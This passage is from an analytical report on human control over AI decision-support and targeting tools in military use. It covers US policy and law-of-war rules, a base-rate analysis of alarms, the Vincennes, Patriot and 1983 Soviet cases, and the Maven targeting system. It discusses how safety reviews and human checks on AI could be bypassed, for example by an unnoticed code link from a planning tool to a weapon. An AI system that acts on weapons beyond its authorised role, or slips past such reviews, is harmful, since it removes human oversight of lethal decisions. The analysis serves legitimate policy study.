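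The memorandum goes further than the directive in one respect, because it requires all AI technologies adopted for national security, including tools that only recommend, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. However, this is a weaker requirement than prior approval, since "controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. A jammer that switches itself on and then informs the captain could meet that definition, because the captain can still switch it off.

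Trump also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the guidance that accompanied it, which had required extra safeguards for high-impact uses of AI, whether or not the AI was part of a weapon. NSPM-11 orders a replacement policy for national security systems and a classified annex, so some of the new rules may be secret.

The passage about AI initiating actions while people monitor comes from a new chapter on the future in the targeting doctrine of April 2026. According to Bloomberg's story in NDTV, the chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. Doctrine gives commanders authoritative guidance, but they may depart from it when circumstances demand.

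A Pentagon official promised Bloomberg that a human would be in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official also said that commanders remain in charge of every decision, which sounds very different.

Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future. The official's assurance doesn't rule out that future. It also leaves open which decisions count as critical, including whether switching on a jammer would be one.

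Bloomberg says the document shows a focus on removing humans from life-and-death decisions, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the passages it quotes support. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. Until the Pentagon publishes the text, outsiders can't judge how important each passage is.

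The Pentagon has general AI guidelines that cover decision support. In a 2021 memo, it set out six Responsible AI tenets, including oversight, verification and monitoring during use. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) lists target identification, surveillance and tactical decisions among the projects' purposes.

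Most of the 10 projects had at least started to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the other 290 or so, and some were at an early stage. But the answers show that a reviewer can't assume a project follows the tenets just because the Pentagon has them.

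A more recent memo is directly relevant to the patrol ship because it concerns weapons against drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of these weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, are exempt from extensive review. A planning tool could plausibly be exempt too.

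The memo also tells the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That is reasonable if someone notices the change. A few lines of code connecting the planning tool to the jammer would be a material change, but it could go unnoticed because the jammer, the model and the screen would all look the same.

The memo leaves existing policies on operational use of the weapons in force, according to the department's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, so the reviewer should have that version.

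Congress may also add rules. A Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval doesn't make them law.

### Who "plans or decides upon" an attack

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies but not the law of armed conflict. The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which protects civilians in wars between states. Most states are parties to it. The US signed but never ratified it, although the US military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions in attacks.

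These rules apply during an armed conflict. If the strait is disputed but nobody is at war, the captain acts mainly under the rules of engagement on self-defence.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so firing at the drone would be an attack. Jamming that only sends it home usually would not be, but the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians would still apply.

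On a narrow reading, the people who plan or decide are the officers with authority to order the attack. When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it declared that these duties bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, a reservation it withdrew in 2005. On this reading the planning tool changes little, because the captain decides to fire and so has to verify the target.

On a broad reading, planning includes the work of people who find, describe and rank targets for the captain. If a language model drafts the plan, the planners include the officers who chose its data, wrote its instructions and passed on its draft. Someone then has a duty to check the step where the language model changed the classifier's "drone" to "hostile drone".

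The broad reading fits the wording better because the treaty lists planning separately from deciding. It also puts duties on the people best placed to catch certain mistakes. But it could spread responsibility across so many people that it becomes hard to say who failed. Under either reading, the software is not a planner with legal duties, and the captain cannot shift blame to it.

Lawyers disagree in a similar way about verification. Captains have always relied on reports from people and instruments, and a permissive lawyer would treat a well-tested classifier as another instrument. That lawyer might add that if the classifier identifies aircraft better than a sailor does, a captain who ignores it has not done everything feasible. A stricter lawyer would reply that accepting a label is different from verifying it, and that the captain needs either an independent check or a good reason to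 trust the label.

The word "feasible" settles part of this. When the UK ratified the protocol, it declared that it takes the word to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. In five minutes, the captain can ask a lookout with binoculars and call the drone's operator by radio, but in 40 seconds there may be time for neither. The permissive view is strongest when the navy has measured the classifier's errors in similar conditions. Nobody has a comparable error rate for a language model's explanation of why a drone is approaching, so the stricter view is much more convincing for those explanations.

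Most of these rules protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid harming civilians, which many lawyers consider slightly less strict than the standard for land. The article also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A ship's captain can do that only if the system gives them a way to stop the attack.

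Article 57 requires the captain to check what the object is. In a war, an enemy military drone is generally a lawful target even if it is only filming. Outside a war, the captain has to know what the drone's operator intends, which even perfect verification under Article 57 wouldn't establish.

### Whether a weapons review reaches advice

Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't define these terms, prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result.

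The case for exempting decision support from weapons reviews is that a recommendation doesn't injure anyone. Armies don't review maps, radios or spreadsheets as weapons, even though they use all three to plan attacks. If every program that influences a commander needed a review, lawyers would have to review software for ordering fuel and would have less time for missiles.

Software that nominates targets arguably requires legal review, because "means or method" is broader than "weapon". Such software affects whom an army attacks at least as much as the choice of missile does. If lawyers review only the missile, they may approve it on the assumption that people will identify targets carefully, while a different office buys software that identifies them carelessly.

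The second argument is convincing for tools that nominate targets but rather weak for a tool that compares fuel routes. A state could apply the article by function, reviewing any tool that helps identify or rank targets or whose output reaches a weapon. The patrol ship's tool would need a review because it proposes firing at a particular object.

A legal review of a language model that proposes military responses would be harder than a review of a missile. Lawyers can ask engineers how far a missile tends to land from its target, but a language model may rank "fire" third in one run and first in the next. Its effect also depends on how readily captains accept its proposals, so the lawyers would need results from testing it with people as well as testing the software.

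Even without Article 36, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review, covering the law of war, when the US military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. But the reviewer must still decide whether the tool is part of a weapon system, and the counter-drone memo encourages a quick answer.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At the start of September 2026, a group of experts worked there on a draft agreement. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the US and Russia secured the removal of a requirement that a person verify a military target identified by AI before a strike. They also secured the removal of a provision on ethics and of requirements that systems work "predictably"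 and "reliably".

This happened on the last day, during about 15 hours of closed-door talks. Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the story, attributes the details to three people familiar with the meeting. Each of the two delegations had about 10 lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. According to Adevărul, the US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN gave the Post no further comment. So the public version comes from people who may have disliked the result.

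At the convention's review conference on 16–20 November, states agreed on a two-year mandate that also asks the experts to recommend the instrument's legal form, so whether it will be binding is undecided. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that this path was "still open", according to Anews.

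The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. It also pointed to a UN resolution from the month before in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Главком, Nicole van Rooijen of the Stop Killer Robots coalition said that the US and Russia don't support binding rules and have disproportionate influence on the talks.

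None of this is likely to produce a rule for the patrol ship's planning tool. The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which a May 2025 version of the experts' text described as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator's intervention. A tool that only proposes a target to a captain doesn't fit that description, because it doesn't engage the target. The deleted requirement to verify AI-identified targets would have come closest to regulating such tools, but it was also part of an agreement about autonomous weapons.

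China's position is also about weapons. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and allowing others that remain under human control. It listed five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, the ban would prohibit very little, because few real weapons do.

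The UK and NATO have policies that cover more than weapons. In 2022 the UK said it opposes AI-enabled weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. In 2024 its defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on the dependable use of AI across defence. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, including accountability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. These principles don't specify when a person has to approve an action.

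The clearest international text on decision support is a US-led political declaration from 2023 on the military use of AI. It explicitly covers decision support systems, and states that endorse it commit to training users to understand a system's limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. These commitments are not legally binding, and China has not endorsed the declaration.

### What applies to a tool that only recommends

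The last column assumes that the tool is separate from any weapon and that nothing happens until a person acts on its output.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it reach the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes, the Pentagon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review. | Probably not. It does if the tool is part of a weapon system. |
| Responsible AI tenets (2021) | They are a memo, which the Pentagon expects its projects to follow. | Yes, in general terms. |
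| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Yes, US agencies. Nobody can enforce it in court. | Yes. The tool must be reliable and controllable, but no person has to approve its proposals. |
| Targeting doctrine (April 2026) | It guides commanders, who can depart from it. | Yes, when they use the tool for targeting. |
| Counter-drone memo (September 2026) | Yes, Pentagon offices that approve equipment. | It may spare the tool an extensive legal review. |
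| Article 57 | Yes, parties to the protocol, in armed conflict. US policy contains a similar duty. | It binds the people who use the tool. How far it binds those who set it up is disputed. |
| Article 36 | Yes, parties to the protocol. | Disputed. The case is strongest for target nomination. |
| Geneva talks | Not yet, and states may choose a non-binding instrument. | Not on the May 2025 description. |
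| China's 2022 proposal | No. | No. |
| UK directive JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, the UK defence ministry. | Yes. |
| NATO principles (2021) | Politically, not legally. | Yes, in general terms. |
| Political declaration (2023) | Politically, not legally. | Yes, by name. |

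## Judging whether an act is aggression

Outside a war, a patrol ship's captain may shoot at a drone only in self-defence. For US forces, the test is whether the other side has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. If a planning tool proposes firing, the proposal already includes a judgement that this test has been met.

### What the rules of engagement ask

The US definitions come from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005 and the Department of Defense (2023) later released with the secret parts removed. The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter written for US military lawyers, still treated the 2005 text as current. Five terms matter most:

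- Hostile act: an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. Force used directly to stop US forces from doing their job also counts.
- Hostile intent: the threat of imminent force against any of these, or the threat of force to stop US forces from doing their job.
- Imminence: a judgment based on all the facts known at the time. The rules give no number of seconds, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate".
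- Necessity: this exists once there is a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and lasts only as long as either continues.
- Proportionality: the response may be stronger than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. (The law of war uses the same word for a different rule, about harm to civilians.)

If the drone drops a bomb on the ship, that is a hostile act. The jamming is harder to classify. It impedes the ship's work, but the definition doesn't make clear whether a radio signal is "force", and the crew doesn't know who is sending it or whether the ship is the target.

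A US commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit, so doing nothing isn't automatically the safe choice. When time and circumstances permit, the rules call for a warning and a chance to withdraw.

Other countries draw these lines differently. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides model rules that any country can use for training and operations. They permit force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or would not be enough. Under the *Operational Law Handbook*, by contrast, US forces should try to de-escalate if they can, but they don't have to.

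The Sanremo Handbook also splits hostile intent into capability and intention, and requires both. It lists possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, coming within weapon range or illuminating a ship with radar. It warns that no checklist is conclusive, and the US rules contain a similar warning.

A list of ways to test intent follows. It includes radio calls, a change of course, warning shots and illuminating the other side with fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons. If a ship uses this radar to test for hostile intent, the other side may count that as a sign of hostile intent.

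### What the instruments can't measure

The ship's instruments can measure the drone's course, speed, height and radio emissions. With a good library of examples, software may also recognize the type of drone and estimate what it could carry. This information indicates much of what the drone can do, but the intention behind its flight has to be inferred, and the same measurements usually fit more than one explanation.

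| What the crew observes | If the drone is attacking | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| It flies straight at the ship at 50 metres a second | It is on an attack run | It is filming, or its route crosses the ship's position |
| It sends no identification signal | Its operator is hiding | It carries no transmitter |
| Nobody answers the radio warning | The operator is ignoring it | The operator isn't listening on that frequency |
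| The ship's satellite navigation fails | The attacker is disrupting the ship | Someone is jamming a different target, and the drone is lost for the same reason |

The US rules for air operations contain a similar list of innocent explanations. Before using force in self-defence against something in the air, a commander should consider whether it might be a civilian aircraft, a defector's aircraft, an aircraft in distress or one whose crew doesn't know its position. They should also consider whether it is unmanned and whether anyone is controlling it. A drone that has lost satellite navigation could fit several of these descriptions.

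### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the navy buys a tool that sounds an alarm when an approach looks like an attack. In tests, it sounds the alarm for 95 percent of attacks and 2 percent of harmless approaches. (All figures here are invented.) The probability that an alarm is right can still differ greatly from 95 percent, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all approaches that are attacks.

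The table follows 100,000 approaches through the same tool, first in a peacetime stand-off and then in open war.

| | Stand-off: 1 in 1,000 is an attack | War: 1 in 10 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless approaches | 99,900 | 90,000 |
| True alarms (95% of attacks) | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms (2% of harmless approaches) | 1,998 | 1,800 |
| All alarms | 2,093 | 11,300 |
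| Share of alarms that are true | 4.5% | 84% |
| Attacks with no alarm | 5 | 500 |

In the stand-off, more than 95 of every 100 alarms are false, because 2 percent of a huge number of harmless approaches is far more than 95 percent of a few attacks. For any base rate *b*, the share of true alarms is

0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*)).

If the proposed response is right whenever the approach is an attack, these shares can go into the earlier test for levels 5 and 6. In that test, acting without an answer is the better default only when *F* / *M* is less than *p* / (1 − *p*). In the stand-off, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 95 / 1,998, or about 1/21, so a mistaken action has to be less than about 1/21 as bad as a missed one for acting to be the better default. In the war, it is 9,500 / 1,800, so a mistaken action can be up to about 5.3 times as bad as a missed one.

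The harm from a mistake changes too. Shooting down a harmless drone may waste ammunition in a war, but in a stand-off it could start one. A limit that works in open war can therefore be wrong for peacetime, even with the same ship, software and test results. Whoever approves the limit should write down the conditions it assumes, and a ship that sails from a war zone to a disputed strait shouldn't keep its old settings.

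In war, the legal question can also shift from conduct to status, in the Operational Law Handbook's terms. Once the proper US authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack it without waiting for it to commit a hostile act or show hostile intent. The crew then has to establish whose drone it is, instead of working out what the drone is about to do, as it must in the stand-off. Software can help with identification, and engineers can test how well it does so.

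This drone isn't an average approach if someone is jamming the ship at the same time, and the calculation can account for that. If jamming accompanies attacks ten times as often as it accompanies harmless approaches, the chance that an alarm is true rises from 4.5 to about 32 percent. But if the tool already used the jamming as a reason to sound the alarm, the captain would be counting it twice. And if jamming goes on in the strait every day, it is only weak evidence of an attack.

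The true base rate is also unknown, because attacks on patrol ships are rare and an enemy that decides to start a war can change the rate overnight. The calculation can still be used to test a proposed limit. A navy that wants the jammer to switch on automatically at every alarm should be able to say what base rate it is assuming and why.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

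The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. A sailor checked the aircraft's identification signal but left the equipment pointed at the airfield area, so it may have picked up another aircraft's reply. The sailor reported the aircraft as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. One officer suggested that it could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the label. Crew members then told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was descending, but it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet when he fired.

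These details come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In it, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Crowe said that Aegis, the ship's computerized air defence system, worked as designed and collected accurate data. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Fogarty found the crew had misinterpreted that data.

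The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how both the crew and the Aegis system contributed to the Vincennes's mistake. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about track 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. The data was correct for the jet, but reassigning the number had made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft.

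A second American ship, the Sides, was also tracking the airliner. Its captain, Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, and he concluded that it was an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis system gave it a better picture than he had. The missing signals reassured Carlson, but Crowe included the lack of clear electronic emissions among the problems that Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, could not discount when judging whether the aircraft was a threat.

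Crowe defended Rogers, who had less than five minutes to decide. He argued that the mistaken F-14 label made little difference, because the aircraft would otherwise have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the default label was as dangerous as the mistaken one. Crowe also pointed out that the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings, but an airliner on a normal flight could do all of that.

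Crowe was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but Fogarty found that neither claim was true.

The case shows that people under fire can interpret accurate data to fit what they already believe, but not that software would have judged better. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and Crowe called that a matter for human judgment. The most obvious remedy was a better display, and he recommended that the navy consider showing whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

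### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on it since the late 1970s, wrote about it in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington research centre. He said that Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, and that it was one of the first US systems to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

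During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

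The board gave three causes. The electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Crews need to work that way during a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

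The board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during about 41,000 coalition flights. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two mistakes and nine correct engagements. So Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake. This is an example of the base-rate problem, though the rate per flight is rough because many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others may have passed several.

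The crews' skills had also declined. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". To correct the software's label, a person needs both the practice and the information to form a different view.

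All nine missiles missed their targets or never reached them, and the board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, so it would be wrong to conclude that automation was a mistake. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to fire at a missile could lead to thousands of deaths, compared with fewer than ten for shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the figures are 1,000 and ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1 percent. The board recommended more operator control, which is sensible when operators have time and good information, but an Iraqi Al Samoud missile took only three or four minutes to arrive.

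### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right; sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new and had problems, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had only detected what looked like rocket flames, and Petrov compared that signal with what he knew about how an attack would begin and how reliable the equipment was.

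Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm is the best-known argument for keeping a person between an alarm and a response. But much of the public story comes from his own recollections years later, and he said he had been far from certain. A different officer might have passed on the warning. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles, and the weakness of that reasoning is that an enemy who knew Soviet officers would dismiss a small attack could start with one.

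All three cases are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did. Nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly ignores a false alarm, so we can't tell from them how often people or machines make mistakes. The mistakes also differed. On the Vincennes people misread accurate data, in Iraq they accepted a wrong classification, and in 1983 Petrov rejected one. A rule of always trusting the person, or always trusting the machine, would have failed in at least one of these cases.

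### An argument for human judgment

Former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos uses his own mistake to argue for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains of Afghanistan for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

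Ramos grants that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting a machine make the decision. He says AI computes probabilities from patterns, while soldiers infer intent from context and behaviour. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and he doesn't think more data will let a machine tell which.

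Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for this, because he was an experienced leader using his judgment, every source agreed, and he was still wrong. A machine with the same inputs might well have made the same mistake. The story is much better evidence for his concession that leaders need something to point out what doesn't fit. It also fits the earlier point that a person can answer for a decision, because Ramos immediately told his commander that this one had been his.

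Ramos limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in simpler environments such as the open ocean and structured airspace, where he says sensors can easily tell objects apart. The Vincennes and Patriot cases cast doubt on this, since both began with a misidentified aircraft. A disputed strait is also much more crowded than the open ocean, because fishing boats, airliners and several countries' patrols all use it.

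### Should a tool label intent?

The patrol ship's tool could display "hostile intent: likely", or it could describe what the drone is doing and list the explanations that remain possible, including innocent ones.

The first argument for the label is that missing a real attack can be deadly. In May 1987, a year before the Vincennes disaster, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the US frigate Stark. The crew didn't shoot back, and 37 sailors died. Crowe wrote that the navy then revised its rules of engagement to clarify that commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". A tool that always offers another innocent explanation could encourage the hesitation those rules were meant to prevent.

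Soldiers have a similar complaint about cautious rules. Gaston (2017) found that a very narrow view of self-defence, typical of European countries, can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous threats and to protect civilians. A British soldier told her that this view created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags".

If the software doesn't label an act as hostile, the captain still has to judge intent. That is the hardest part of the decision, and the captain may be tired and have only five minutes to make it. Software at least applies the same standard at any hour. Leaving out the label also doesn't make a description neutral, because a phrase like "flying an attack profile" sounds like an observation but already suggests hostile intent.

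One argument against relying on AI to judge hostile intent is that its judgments are hard to test. Engineers can count a classifier's errors, but to do the same for "hostile intent" they would need records of many approaches where the other side's plans are known. Real attacks are too few, and staged ones only show what the navy expects an attacker to do. Without a measured error rate and a base rate, a assessment that an attack is "likely" doesn't correspond to a definite probability. A language model's own tendencies can also affect how it assesses a crisis.

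Crews also tend to keep believing a label once it is assigned. The Vincennes crew kept the label "F-14" even after someone suggested the aircraft was commercial, and Patriot operators had learned to trust their software's output. "Hostile" is worse than most labels because it has a legal meaning. Under the US rules, demonstrated hostile intent gives a commander the right to use force, so a tool that displays that phrase comes close to displaying permission to fire. If the word enters the shared track list, other equipment may act on it.

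The objections to the label are stronger in a peacetime stand-off than when an incoming missile is seconds away, the situation for which the US directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. In a stand-off, attacks are rare, so most "hostile" labels would be false, and a false one could have terrible consequences. In the missile case, few innocent objects fly like a ballistic missile, and engineers can measure how often the system mistakes something else for one. Even then, the label should identify the object as a "ballistic missile" without describing anyone's intent. Patriot's mistakes show that this label needs testing too.

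Showing the captain a deadline addresses the worry about missed attacks better than labelling the drone's approach as aggression. If the gun has to fire before the drone is within 2 km (an invented figure), and the drone will get there in four minutes and 20 seconds, the tool can count down to that moment without any label for the drone's intent. The captain can see how long it is safe to keep asking questions, and still decides what to do when the countdown reaches zero.

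The patrol ship's screen would show the probable type of drone with its score, its course, the unanswered warning and the countdown. Below these, it would list three possible explanations, an attack, filming or a navigation failure, and a way to check each. A lookout could search for a bomb under the drone. The ship could also turn, which is one of the tests in the Sanremo handbook. If the drone flies straight on, it probably wasn't aiming at the ship. If it follows, a navigation failure becomes much less likely, but the drone may still only be filming.

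## Setting the limit for surveillance and target nomination

Suppose the drone films the patrol ship, then flies back to the coast. The captain's emergency is over, but the software can keep working. It can follow the drone home, examine the building where it lands, work out who uses that building, and propose the building or one of those people as a target. None of these steps fires a weapon, so it isn't obvious which one should require a person's decision.

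### From pointing a camera to choosing a missile

The table follows the software through eight tasks. Real systems often combine several of them.

| Task | In the invented case | What an error costs | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point a sensor | The camera stays on the drone | A few seconds of looking the wrong way | The operator, who sees an empty picture |
| Track | The software follows the drone to a building | If it confuses two drones, every later step concerns the wrong building | Anyone who replays the track or has a second radar |
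| Recognize an object | It labels a truck outside "launcher" | An ordinary truck becomes suspicious | An analyst who looks at the image |
| Fuse sources | It merges the image with radio intercepts and an old record that calls the building a depot | Stale information looks as current as the rest | Someone who opens each source and checks its date |
| Link a person to a group | It connects a man to a militia because his phone is often near the truck | A driver or a cousin becomes a "member" | An analyst who knows something else about him |
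| Nominate a target | It puts the building, or the man, on a list of candidates for attack | Everyone who reads the list may assume that somebody has checked it | Target reviewers and lawyers |
| Rank targets | It places the building third out of 200 | Commanders attack a doubtful target early and leave a dangerous one for later | A commander who can see the reasons for the order |
| Match a weapon | It proposes a missile and a time | The blast kills people whom a smaller weapon would have spared | Weapons specialists, and whoever authorizes the launch |

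Mistakes towards the bottom of the table do more harm and are harder to notice. An operator can see when a camera is pointing at empty sea, but an entry that reads "militia member, high confidence" looks the same whether it is true or false, and reviewers usually see a summary instead of the phone records.

Fusing sources is risky because it can count the same observation more than once. If three databases list the building as a depot, but two of them copied the entry from the third years ago, the navy has one old observation that looks like three confirmations. Adding more databases that copied the same entry makes the claim look stronger without making it more likely to be true.

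Linking people to groups is the task with the weakest evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe systems that use a person's contacts to predict whether they belong to a terrorist organization or how senior they are in it. But a fighter's doctor, brother and grocer share many of his contacts. An analyst can check a photograph to see whether a truck has a launch rail, whereas no photograph shows whether someone is a member of a group. Someone wrongly linked to a group also can't correct the record, because they don't know it exists.

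### Why watching is automated, and where it stops being harmless

Militaries automate surveillance because they collect far more pictures and signals than people can examine, and because most mistakes do very little harm. The earlier test for acting without an answer can be rearranged to require that the chance of being right exceed *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a mistaken action and *M* is the harm from a missed one.

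Suppose that watching a harmless man is a tenth as bad as failing to watch a dangerous one. Then watching makes sense if the chance that he is dangerous exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If attacking a harmless man is ten times as bad as failing to attack a dangerous one, the threshold for attack is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Both ratios are invented, and the law of armed conflict doesn't leave the decision to attack to such a calculation. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. But the gap between the thresholds shows why reusing surveillance data for attack can be dangerous. A man with an estimated 30 percent chance of being dangerous belongs on the watch list but not on the strike list. If a new office inherits the watch list and treats it as a list of enemies, it will attack mostly harmless people, even though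 the software did its original job well.

Sending a sensor somewhere can also provoke the other side. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unarmed American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, and the United States said it hadn't. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then, by his own account, called it off ten minutes before it was due. Software allowed to choose its own flight path near a disputed border can therefore start a crisis even if it controls no weapons.

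A search radar sweeps the whole sky, and other crews expect it. A fire-control radar holds a narrow beam on one object, which can look like preparation to shoot. In December 2018, Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming such a radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and the dispute damaged military relations between the two friendly countries for years. On the patrol ship, the software may turn cameras and listen for signals by itself, but it should need approval (level 5) to switch on the fire-control radar or send one of the ship's own drones towards the coast.

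### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, an American software system, covers most of the entries in the table. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The data company Palantir now builds it under a $1.3 billion contract, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. In May 2025, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said the system had more than 20,000 active users. NATO bought a version the same year.

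Military Times also reported that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. If that is accurate, a reviewer should not count the draft as a legal check, because a justification written by the same system that proposed the target will tend to repeat the system's mistakes.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the best account of Maven's speed. People involved in a Pentagon inquiry said that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that before the attack on Iran in February 2026, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how quickly the targets were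 checked, because planners can prepare a target months before a strike.

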